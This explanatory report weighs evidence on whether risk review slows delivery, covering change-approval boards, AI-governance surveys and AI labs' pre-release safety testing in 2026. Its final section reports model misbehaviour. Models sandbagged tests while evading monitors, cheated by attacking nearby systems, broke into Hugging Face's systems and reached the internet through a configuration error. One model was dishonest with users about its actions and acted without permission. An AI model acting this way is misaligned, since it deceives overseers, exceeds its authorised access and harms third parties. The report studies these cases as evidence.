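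The FCA, quoted by Johnston, found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected no changes in 2019. The FCA said this "raises questions" about how well boards work as a check. The law firm Osborne Clarke described the pattern as rubber-stamping, and suspected that firms had overstated to the FCA their confidence in their own ability to assess risk.

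A board that approves most changes can still be useful. If 6% of the major changes that reach a board would cause an incident, a board with perfect foresight would reject those and approve the other 94%. The approval rate doesn't show whether a board rejected the right changes. Suppose a board sees 1,000 major changes and rejects 100, and 34 of the 900 it approves cause incidents, in line with the FCA's average. The 100 rejected changes would include about four that would have caused incidents if the board picked them at random, but may include dozens if it chose well.

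Boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The FCA's figures imply that an average firm made roughly 2,850 major changes in the year, and about 108 of them caused incidents. A board that approved everything stopped none of those 108 changes at its meetings. It may have prevented other incidents earlier, because developers who expect hard questions may fix or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting, and a manager may screen out the worst requests. These effects wouldn't appear in a count of rejections. But if the benefit comes from making developers write a test plan and a plan for undoing the change, a company could require both without making anyone wait for a meeting.

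According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the FCA suggested another explanation, that boards coordinate changes more than they check quality. Such a board would, for example, prevent a network upgrade during the payroll run. It would reschedule many changes and reject very few. DORA also wants boards to keep a coordinating role, although a shared calendar might handle much of the coordination.

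A board also can't stop a change that never reaches it. *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (sysdesign-wiki, 2023) describes an outage at the Swedish bank after a change that bypassed its process. The regulator found that none of the bank's controls caught the deviation, although the bank had documented its procedures.

Emergency changes often go ahead without the usual checks, so they give a rough idea of how changes fare under lighter review. They caused incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less often than changes in general. The FCA thought that staff might be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that an incident might already be open, in which case a failed fix might not count as a new one. Emergency fixes may also be smaller than most changes. The figure gives some reason to doubt that the usual checks prevent most incidents, but with these other possible explanations,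 it doesn't show that the checks are unnecessary.

Advisers drew opposite lessons from the approval rate. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, recommended making better use of boards and reviewing risks more thoroughly. Johnston, whose company sells software that automates change records, wanted to get rid of boards. The FCA's data can't show which approach is better, because they include no comparison of similar changes with and without a board.

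Firms could test whether approval boards affect incident rates by letting a random half of their major changes skip the board after peer review. Detecting a fall in the incident rate from 5% to 3.8% would take roughly 4,600 changes in each half. Four average firms could collect that many within a year at the volumes in the FCA's sample. They could also measure how long changes wait for approval, which the published FCA findings don't report.

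### Evidence in favour of change management

The FCA's other findings support good change management, though not approval boards in particular. The FCA reported that changes were more successful at firms with strong governance and risk management. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than those with newer ones. Smaller, more frequent releases were also associated with higher success rates, which fits DORA's view that slow approval causes harm by encouraging large batches.

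Forrester's research had similar results. Effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, meaning that systems were running more of the time, but sending every change to a board was not correlated with better availability, business results or failure rates. A separate survey, Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, found that the firms with the most effective change management automated more of their testing and relied much less on manual approval.

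These findings rely on respondents' own judgment of whether their change management is effective. People whose systems rarely fail will naturally say that it is, even if something else explains the low failure rate. DORA's surveys have the same weakness as Cisco's privacy surveys, because one person describes both the process and the results. Still, neither DORA nor Forrester found any benefit from sending every change to a board, and that agreement is meaningful because Forrester has no obvious reason to share DORA's conclusions.

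### When AI writes the code

Peer review is quick only while colleagues have time to do it. A team that makes 80 changes a week and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one needs 20 hours a week for review. If AI tools double its output, it needs 40 hours, or one person's working week. A board would cope no better, because even five minutes per change would mean more than 13 hours of meetings a week.

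InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merged into its code each month. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026), based on a report by the software company JetBrains, describes teams under pressure from the volume of code awaiting review. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that the time engineers save by writing code with AI often goes to checking it.

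More changes also seem to mean more failures. In DORA's 2025 survey, teams that used AI more released more software but had less stable systems. Google Cloud (2025) concludes from the survey that more changes cause instability unless a team has strong automated tests, good version control and fast feedback. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes that good engineering protects teams in this way. It found that volume rose and quality fell at every later stage, and that the gap widened as companies used AI more. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits if companies worry about quality, but its data come from the development process and not only from people's impressions.

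One response is to let AI do the reviewing as well. Since September 2026, GitHub's AI assistant Copilot has been able to approve code changes as well as comment on them (Smith, 2026, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*). This could cut the wait for a reviewer to minutes. But if the same model writes and approves a change, it may miss the same mistake both times, and the separation between author and approver becomes a formality. Spotify, by contrast, reworked its testing, monitoring and ability to reverse changes. Being able to reverse a change reduces the harm from a fault that review misses.

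### Why cheap reversal allows light review

A team that keeps every version of its software can reinstall the previous one when a change goes wrong. It can also release a change to 1% of customers first, so that a fault affects few people before someone notices it. With these safeguards, releasing a change is a fairly safe test of it, and often a better one than a committee's opinion.

In the postcode example, the board adds about 12 days. If it also halves the risk of failure from 4% to 2%, the expected saving in rework is 2% of the repair time. The board therefore brings stable deployment forward only if a repair takes more than 600 days (12 ÷ 0.02). Undoing this change takes perhaps an hour, so the expected saving is about 72 seconds.

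The result is different for a bank moving its accounts to a new system. If a board cuts the risk of failure from 30% to 15% and a failure takes 180 days to repair, the board saves an average of 27 days of repairs and adds a 12-day delay. These calculations include only time, but even a short failure may do enough damage to justify the delay if it stops people from paying for food or calling an ambulance.

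Moves from an old system to a new one tend to be hard to reverse. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) notes that several of the worst technology incidents of the previous decade came from failed attempts to move off old systems. Once customers have made payments on the new system for a day, reinstalling the old one leaves the accounts inconsistent, because the old records lack that day's payments. A company also can't take back money it has sent to the wrong person or personal data it has published by mistake.

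A company also has to notice a fault before it can reverse the change. An error that overcharges interest by a few pence might go unnoticed for months. Correcting the code might then take ten minutes, and refunding customers might take a year. DORA measures time to restore service from when someone detects the problem, so a team could report a recovery time of ten minutes for this failure.

A slower review with more people makes sense for changes that are hard to undo. Forrester calls boards an excellent way to examine complex changes. In *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, similarly encourages firms to have their top management explicitly approve the scope, budget and risk tolerance of the largest projects, such as replacing a core banking platform. (This DORA is an EU law unrelated to the survey programme.)

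The difficulty is deciding which changes need the board's review. ServiceNow, which sells change-management software, gives an example policy in which low-risk changes with a high enough success score skip the board after automated checks and peer review. A success score alone would be a poor guide, because a change that is very likely to work may still be impossible to undo if it fails. A single line of code that deletes old customer records may look trivial to a reviewer, but it needs more scrutiny than a complete redesign of an online shop's home page.

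## Corporate surveys on AI governance and adoption

AI is harder for a company to control than changes to its own software, because an employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes by opening a website. AI governance, a company's attempt to control its uses of AI, typically consists of a register of those uses, an approval step for new ones, rules on data and tools, and monitoring of tools in use. Only the approval step is internal risk review, so a survey about "governance" may be measuring something else.

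Suppose a customer service team wants a chatbot to summarise complaints. The team enters the idea in the register, states which customer data the chatbot will see, and waits for an answer from the legal and security departments or an AI committee. The reviewers may approve the idea with conditions. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use at work, lists typical conditions, such as limiting ChatGPT to certain departments, requiring training first, keeping confidential documents out of it, or having staff remove names from whatever they enter. Deloitte expects more conditions for AI agents, including limits on what an agent can decide without a person, monitoring that flags unusual behaviour, and a record of every action.

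### Early surveys, 2023 and 2024

The first surveys after ChatGPT's release were more about whether workers hid their use of it than about governance. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) cites a February 2023 survey by Fishbowl, a workplace social network, in which 70% of workers who used ChatGPT at work had not told their employer. Samsung banned the tool, lifted the ban, and then discovered that three engineers had entered sensitive company information into it, including source code.

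A year later, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Plan to Adopt AI Solutions* (2024) reported that 55% of organisations surveyed intended to adopt generative AI within a year. Neither result shows whether governance made adoption faster or slower. Later surveys address that question, but their results conflict.

### Surveys that credit governance

The finding that organisations with formal governance are twice as likely to adopt AI agents comes from an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals in summer 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, analysed the answers. According to the Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), 46% of respondents with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of agents, compared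 with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still developing a policy.

Security Boulevard reported that only 26% of respondents had comprehensive policies, which is about 78 people. About 36 of them, or 46%, had adopted agents early. With a sample that small, the 46% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The gap is probably not all chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

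The policies may also have had little effect on the adoption of agents. Among organisations whose boards were fully aware of AI's security implications, 55% had comprehensive policies, about twice the share in the whole sample. A board that follows AI closely may well ask for both a policy and some agents. A company might also finish its policy only after learning from its first agents what the policy needs to cover.

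All three groups either had a policy or were writing one, so the survey can't compare review with no review. At most it compares clear rules with unclear ones, and it measures whether organisations had adopted agents, not how long adoption took. The Alliance called governance a "predictor", which need not be a cause, but the headline of SecurityBrief UK's *Strong AI governance drives faster secure adoption* (2025) presents governance as a cause of faster adoption. Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), the page that promotes the survey, invites readers to learn why Google's own Gemini models have reached 48% adoption, compared with 70% for GPT in the survey.

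Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) draws on a much larger survey of 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries, conducted in August and September 2025. 25% of respondents said their organization had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 21% said it had a mature model for governing AI agents. Both figures describe the whole sample, so they don't show whether companies with mature governance deployed more. Deloitte could check by comparing the roughly 680 respondents who reported mature governance with the other 2,550 or so.

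Deloitte recommends building governance before scaling up, and it reports that companies succeeding with agents start with lower-risk uses and expand deliberately. But it also lists security reviews and compliance checks, along with infrastructure, integration and maintenance, among the things that a live system needs and a pilot doesn't. It describes projects that were supposed to take three months and took 18, and attributes the delay to the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, which faster review would do little to solve.

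### Where the 12-fold figure comes from

Databricks reports that companies using AI governance put over 12 times more projects into production. It based this figure on records of what customers did on its platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. This is an advantage over the surveys, which rely on respondents' memory or opinion, but the figure is weakened by what Databricks counts as governance.

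Databricks describes governance as a software layer that defines how data is used and sets guardrails and rate limits. Rate limits, which cap the number of requests an application can send to a model, are useful mainly once the application is running. A firm can turn on these controls without having any approval step, and a firm that reviews every project by hand but doesn't use the software would presumably count as ungoverned. The figure therefore does not measure internal risk review.

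Databricks doesn't say which companies it compared with those using governance tools. If it used the average firm, as SiliconANGLE reported, and that average includes the firms with governance tools, then fewer than one firm in twelve had them. With a larger share, their own projects would raise the average too much for a 12-fold gap. The firms with governance tools would then be a small and unusual group. For example, if they are 5% of customers and everyone else averages 2 projects, they would need to average 57 projects, which is 12 times the overall average of 4.75 (0.05 × 57 + 0.95 × 2).

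CIO Dive called governance a key driver of adoption and wrote that governed companies move 12 times more projects "from pilot to production than their counterparts". This figure compares numbers of projects, not success rates, though readers could easily take it to mean that governed companies' pilots succeed more often. For example, a company that puts 24 of its 240 pilots into production has 12 times as many live projects as a company that puts 2 of its 4 into production, but its success rate is 10%, compared with 50% at the smaller company.

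Reverse causation could still produce the whole gap, if firms buy governance tools only once they have many projects to track. Use of AI Gateway, Databricks' governance tool, rose sevenfold in nine months, so at least six in seven of the customers using it at the end of that period had not been using it at the start. Many of their projects may well have started before they adopted the tool.

Databricks also reports that companies using the other kind of tool it favours, for evaluating AI models, get nearly 6 times more projects into production. It is much more likely that companies using either tool are heavy users of AI than that the tools caused these increases. If the tools did cause them and their effects multiplied, a company that bought both could expect about 72 times as many projects, which is implausible.

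Databricks probably has the data to settle the question. It could track each customer's project count in the months before and after the customer first used AI Gateway, and compare it with the counts of similar customers that started later. If the count mostly rises before first use, firms are buying governance tools because they already have many projects.

### Surveys that blame governance

In February and March 2026, the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton asked 950 senior business leaders in ten industries to name up to three organisational factors that contributed to AI underperformance or failure. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*, 46% chose "governance or compliance barriers", ahead of insufficient training at 31% and insufficient data readiness at 23%.

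Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) describes the barriers as "failures". The wording matters because "barrier" suggests that governance got in the way, while "failure" suggests that it was missing or didn't work. Grant Thornton prefers the second reading. Its page for technology companies argues that regulatory uncertainty often comes from inside the company, because "governance architecture is absent" (Grant Thornton, 2026). Some respondents may have meant that, but others may have meant a committee that took four months to answer, and the 46% figure doesn't separate the two. Grant Thornton also has a commercial interest in its reading, since an advisory firm can sell more to companies that need governance than to companies that need less of it.

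The firm's report describes central review bodies that are overwhelmed by new AI uses and slow the business without reducing risk, but it also states that organisations with stronger governance adopt AI faster. As evidence for the second claim, it reports that 74% of leaders at organisations with fully integrated AI were very confident of passing an independent governance audit within 90 days, compared with 7% at those still running pilots. This shows that organisations further along with AI feel better prepared for an audit, but they have also had more time to prepare, and the survey did not measure how quickly they adopted AI.

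Grant Thornton anticipates this objection in a note that says the groups are "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey". But the survey ran once, for less than a month, so it didn't follow any organisation from one stage to the next. Some organisations in the pilot stage may never leave it, with or without governance.

A Zapier survey in early 2026 produced the strongest-sounding evidence against governance. Its 200 respondents worked at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Canada or Europe, and half of them were directors or more senior. Of these 100 leaders, 93% said that governance constraints stopped AI initiatives from reaching production at least occasionally. A useful review should stop some projects, and the 93% figure doesn't distinguish companies where review stops one project in fifty from those where it stops most of them.

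The same leaders gave less dramatic answers when Zapier asked how teams deal with governance delays. 44% said teams wait for approval, 27% said they reduce the project's scope, and 27% mentioned exceptions or temporary workarounds. Only 2% said projects get paused or abandoned. So governance may occasionally stop a project at nearly every company, but usually only delay projects or make them smaller.

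Delay seems almost universal, since 99% of leaders and 97% of practitioners (managers and senior technical staff) reported some. Among practitioners, 67% said governance delays add at least nine hours a month to their work, or about 6% of a full-time job. These answers don't show how many weeks late a launch was. Zapier also excluded companies with no AI or only experimental pilots, so the survey may have missed the worst cases, in which strict governance had kept a company at the pilot stage.

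In Zapier's survey, three quarters of practitioners agreed that their organisation had clearly documented expectations for AI governance, but 69% found those expectations hard to turn into decisions about a particular system. A written policy is therefore a poor measure of whether review is clear, which is also a problem for the Cloud Security Alliance's comparison. When asked what creates the most tension with delivery speed, 24% of leaders chose manual approvals and 23% chose the late discovery of data, security or compliance problems. Earlier review might prevent some of these late discoveries, which are a form of rework.

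Zapier sells software that connects business applications, and the wording of its survey questions helps its sales pitch. Almost all leaders (96%) agreed that embedding governance in tools and workflows helps teams move faster with confidence. But when asked to choose what had actually helped them scale AI securely, only 9% picked embedded enforcement, which came last. People readily agree with a pleasant statement when they don't have to weigh it against alternatives. Zapier concludes that companies need governance that is built into their workflows and works across AI providers.

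| Survey | What the sponsor sells | What "governance" meant | Comparison it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance and Google | Google sells cloud and AI services | Having a comprehensive AI policy | Clear review against unclear review, weakly |
| Deloitte | Consulting | Respondents' own view of its maturity | None, since it reports governance and deployment separately |
| Databricks | AI governance software | Using governance software | None, since firms without the software may still review projects |
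| Grant Thornton | Advisory services | "Barriers", and confidence about an audit | None |
| Zapier | Automation software | Reviews, approvals and policies | Opinions on why unclear review is slow, with no comparison group |

No survey in the table compares review with no review or with a ban. As with Cisco's privacy surveys, the same people usually describe both the governance and its results, and their answers suit the sponsor surprisingly often.

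### An experiment with managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, 2019) ran a randomised experiment in August 2019 to test how US managers react to news of AI rules. They kept responses from 1,245 managers at healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of five short texts, then chose the number of business processes, from none to ten or more, in which they would adopt AI over the following year.

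All the texts began with the benefits of AI. The control text then mentioned transparency, bias, safety and privacy but not regulation, so any difference between the groups came from reading about regulation, not just from thinking about risk. Managers planned to use AI in an average of 3.4 processes.

| What the text described | Change in the planned number of processes, compared with the control text |
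|---|---|
| A proposed general AI law | 0.55 fewer, or about 16% of the average |
| Existing laws that already apply to AI | A slightly larger fall, though not distinguishable from 0.55 |
| The approach of the industry's own regulator | A smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| California's new privacy law | A fall that was significant only with the full set of statistical controls |

The general law was the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would have made large firms assess their own AI systems. Such assessment is a kind of compulsory internal review, so this is the nearest thing to randomised evidence comparing review with no review. It suggests that review lowers planned adoption. However, the text emphasised disclosing the assessment results to a government agency, and managers may have disliked that more than the assessment itself.

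Managers who read about existing laws reacted at least as strongly, although the text only reminded them of rules that already applied. Lee and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI. If so, clearer rules could raise adoption without being looser. The weaker reaction to industry regulators seems to support this, but less strongly than it first appears, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not without the two being reliably different. The text for transport managers also said that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers, so it described a lighter approach as well as a more specific one.

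Reading about the general law also led managers to move 3 percentage points of their AI budget into strategy, mostly from staff training and buying AI products. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off in which managers took ethical issues more seriously but planned less adoption. More thought at the start might prevent rework later, but the experiment was a survey of about seven minutes and did not track the managers' projects.

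Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* found that managers reacted more strongly to this information in smaller firms, which have fewer people to deal with new rules. The paper acknowledges that it measured intentions and not behaviour. It also dates from before ChatGPT, when adopting AI usually meant a deliberate project that a manager had to approve.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a newer experiment, checked intentions against actions. It gave German tax advisers information about automation, asked about their plans, and linked their answers to the job vacancies they posted over the following months. The information had no detectable effect on vacancies. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment with information about governance, which could usefully measure how many AI tools each firm was using a year later.

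### Danish workers and their employers

*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) has better data on what workers do when employers restrict or encourage AI. Statistics Denmark invited a representative sample of workers to take a survey, drawn from 11 occupations where chatbots could save a lot of time, such as accounting, teaching and software development. About 18,000 answered between November 2023 and January 2024.

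Some workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but still didn't intend to use it. Of these, 36% said their employer restricted its use and 42% said they needed training. Respondents could give several reasons, so lifting every restriction would have freed fewer than 36% of them to use it. The restrictions mattered most in jobs that involve sensitive information, such as financial advice and law. These responses suggest that bans keep some willing people from using AI. The need for training also makes the managers' decision to cut it look unfortunate.

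In an experiment, Humlum and Vestergaard told randomly chosen workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save. Those workers changed their beliefs but used ChatGPT no more than the others over the next two weeks. Employers' restrictions could explain this result, but so could habit. It also shows again that beliefs or plans can change without a change in use.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a later survey, answered by about 25,000 workers in late 2024, that found far fewer bans. About 43% of the workers had employers that encouraged chatbot use, 21% had employers that allowed it, and 6% had employers that prohibited it. The table shows how use varied with what the employer did, after adjusting for occupation, age, gender and experience.

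| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| No encouragement, company chatbot or training | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use rose from 7% with no initiative to 28% with all three. These figures deserve more trust than any vendor's survey because the sample was large and representative, and the pattern held when the researchers used co-workers' answers to measure what an employer did. Firms that encouraged chatbots were also similar to those that didn't. Age, size, productivity and similar characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation.

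Humlum and Vestergaard still call the link descriptive. An employer may encourage chatbots because its staff already like them, which would be reverse causation again. Good management could also explain part of the link. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reviews evidence from several countries that better-managed organisations use AI more, partly because they give workers more encouragement, tools and training.

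The Danish figures cover permission and support, so they can't be used to compare employers that reviewed chatbots with those that didn't. An employer that encourages chatbots might have spent six months checking them first or might not have checked them at all. Encouragement does make it clear to workers that they are allowed to use the tool, which an unfinished review or an unwritten policy does not. The survey can therefore help compare clear permission with silence. The 41% also can't be taken as the rate of use under a ban, because the group without initiatives can include employers that allowed chatbots, prohibited them or had no policy.

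Approving a tool may not be enough to get many employees to use it. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines one firm's usage records after it opened an AI assistant to the whole company on March 1, 2025. By the end of the month, 14.8% of the employees studied had tried it. The firm then required each of them to make 200 queries, and the share rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The requirement reached every branch at once, so it is impossible to tell how many people would have started anyway, and some may have entered queries only to meet the target. But if about 85% of employees don't try a tool in its first month, approving it a few weeks sooner would have brought adoption forward only a little.

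Companies in Deloitte's survey had given around 60% of their workers access to approved AI tools, but fewer than 60% of those with access used them in their daily work. No more than about 36% of all workers were therefore using an approved tool in their daily work. Slow approval was no longer the obstacle for workers who had access but did not use the tools daily.

### Unapproved use

Many employees don't wait for approval. In the OneTrust survey, a third of decision-makers had seen staff turn to unapproved AI because approved tools came too slowly. This could be common, since 41% of workers in the Danish data had used chatbots at work although their employer had done nothing to help them. Some of those employers had allowed it, so not all of this use was unapproved.

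When people use a tool before it is approved, official records exaggerate both the delay caused by review and the gain from approval. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes six months to review a chatbot, and 41 of them use it on personal accounts in the meantime. The company then approves it, encourages everyone to use it, and finds that 76 people do. Its records show a gain of 76 users, but the actual gain is 35 because 41 people were already using the chatbot.

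For six months, the review in this example left 35 people without a tool they would have used and the other 41 without a company version that could connect to internal files. But a faster review would have saved the company less time than its figures suggest. Its greater benefit might have been safety, because the 41 people would have spent less time entering company data into a tool that nobody had checked.

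Slow approval can delay official adoption of an AI tool without delaying its use, but only if employees can get the tool on their own. A nurse can paste notes into a chatbot without permission, but she can't connect an AI system to the hospital's patient records. For systems like that, slow approval delays use too. Surveys that ask about "AI" in general don't separate the two kinds of tools, which may be one reason they find both widespread delay and rapid adoption.

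Approval also doesn't end the risk of misuse. Samsung's engineers entered their source code after the company had lifted its ban, so permission without effective rules on data can lead to the same leaks as secret use. Monitoring could catch such cases, but it may discourage people from using AI. In a randomised experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), some workers knew that a human resources specialist could see how much they relied on an AI's recommendations. They relied on the recommendations 14% less than workers whose use was private (roughly 26% of the time, compared with 30.5%), and did the task worse as a result.

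These workers presumably feared that relying on AI would make them look less capable. Monitoring by a security team that only looks for leaked data might worry people less, but employees can't always tell who reads the logs. A company that wants hidden AI use recorded in its register therefore has to persuade staff that reporting a tool won't count against them. Otherwise, some will use AI less and others will keep using it secretly.

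## Safety testing before release at AI labs, and what labs say about its effect on speed

Most companies in those surveys use AI models that someone else built. The developers of the most capable models, known as AI labs, must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. A lab that gets this wrong can harm people who never bought its product. Most public evidence on how long the decision takes comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI delayed one major model, dropped another and twice paused some of its training.

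### From a trained model to a release

The leading labs have written policies that call for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main thresholds. If a model's dangerous capabilities reach the High level, OpenAI doesn't release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

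OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI, the group then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, went through a demanding version of this process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on an initial hacking test, which involved turning known security flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected web browser, and it found a way to run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. Labs have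 to write harder tests for a model this capable, which takes time.

OpenAI then had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra doing damage by itself. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. In another test, staff gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

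When labs release a model, they publish a report on it called a system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarizes Astra's system card, reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed when testers told it to evade the monitoring software. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for Astra than for a model that can't do this. OpenAI released Astra anyway, noting that these findings came largely from tests in which the model had been told to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

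OpenAI has since added more checks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model must now pass a safety review before employees use it outside the research environment and another before public release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards on site.

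Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on risk reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers what these reports contain, when the company publishes them and how outsiders review them. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Google DeepMind's similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, also ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability.

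### How long the safety work took in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training, and a few weeks later it found that Astra might be Critical. The table lists the interruptions for which OpenAI has given dates or lengths.

| What happened | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
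| OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face breach | Summer 2026 | 2 weeks |
| It held back a large training run for later versions of Astra | Until August 28 | More than 2 weeks |
| It strengthened safeguards after finding that Astra might be Critical | August 7 to September 3 | 27 days |
| It paused training and testing after a research model reached the internet | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
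| It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | No release |

The 27 days are the closest figure to a measured review period, but they are neither the time spent on testing nor the delay to the release. OpenAI had already tested Astra before August 7, since it reported findings that day. It had not announced a release date from which to measure a delay, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted at the time that the planned timing was unclear.

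The extra safeguards delayed Astra's release by anywhere from 0 to 27 days, depending on when between August 7 and September 3 it would otherwise have been ready. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release over "several weeks", which suggests the true figure is well above zero. The earlier pause also stopped some of Astra's training, which could have added up to two more weeks. The safety work therefore delayed the release by about six weeks at most, unless OpenAI held it up in ways it hasn't described.

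The release date also doesn't reflect restrictions on who could use the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. OpenAI planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then widen access for people defending computer systems. A security firm outside the first group could therefore wait much longer than 27 days for the features it wanted. OpenAI also warned that the new monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so some of the slowdown continues after release.

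Astra's release time does not include the held-back training run, because that run was for later versions. A lab that reports only the days between finishing a model and launching it would leave out such delays, although they may postpone the next model by weeks.

No public study compares a lab's release times with and without safety review. This comparison is also getting harder to make because some of these checks now help labs comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. A lab could still measure the delay by asking product staff, before they see any safety results, to record when each model would be ready without safety review. The gap between that date and the launch would be a fair estimate, as long as staff didn't start naming early dates to make the safety team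 look slow.

### Safety work and other causes of delay

OpenAI has given slightly different reasons for the summer's delays. *Path to Astra* says the company paused training after the Hugging Face breach to make its training systems more secure. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The breach and the finding about Astra were both reasons to strengthen security, so nobody outside the company can say how many days of delay each one caused.

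OpenAI spent much of this time rebuilding computer systems rather than testing models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes engineers moving research jobs one by one into more isolated environments. The work was necessary for safety. A faster testing team would not have shortened it, but starting earlier might have. In June 2025, OpenAI had set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Preparing like this allows work on the safeguards and the model to proceed at the same time, just as a hospital can negotiate a trial's contract during its ethics review.

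Safety work can also contribute to a shortage of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models as they run adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them. If training consisted entirely of running models and OpenAI could get no more chips, 10 weeks of work would take 12. The real delay must be smaller, because training also involves other computation, such as adjusting the models, and OpenAI can buy more capacity.

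These figures allow a rough test of the rework argument. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It had not applied its monitoring to all research runs that used tools. If monitoring takes up 2 weeks in every 10, it must prevent at least one two-week pause in every 10 weeks of work to make up for that time. That is a demanding standard, though it would be easier to meet if monitoring took less time. The two pauses between July and October also make it more plausible that monitoring could meet it.

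However, better monitoring can increase the number of pauses, at least at first. The September pause began because monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. Without them, training might have continued until the model did some damage or someone noticed by chance. The calculation also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face, which is a better reason for the safeguards than the two weeks OpenAI lost.

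### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a model for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help, but worse in two respects: it was sometimes dishonest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, even when using an outside tool that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

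Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while Zeff described it as a cancellation. OpenAI later said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The distinction matters for measuring speed because an average of OpenAI's release times would leave out a cancelled model, and so would not show any slowdown from the safety team's most drastic decision of the year.

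GPT-6.2 Astra, a better model, came out in mid-November, roughly two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 was due. Astra may have been due then anyway, in which case the decision to drop GPT-6.1 meant that users went a few weeks without a more capable but less trustworthy model. Dropping a model is easier when its successor is nearly finished, and OpenAI told Zeff that it expected its next models to be more capable still. The same decision would be much harder for a lab that released one model a year.

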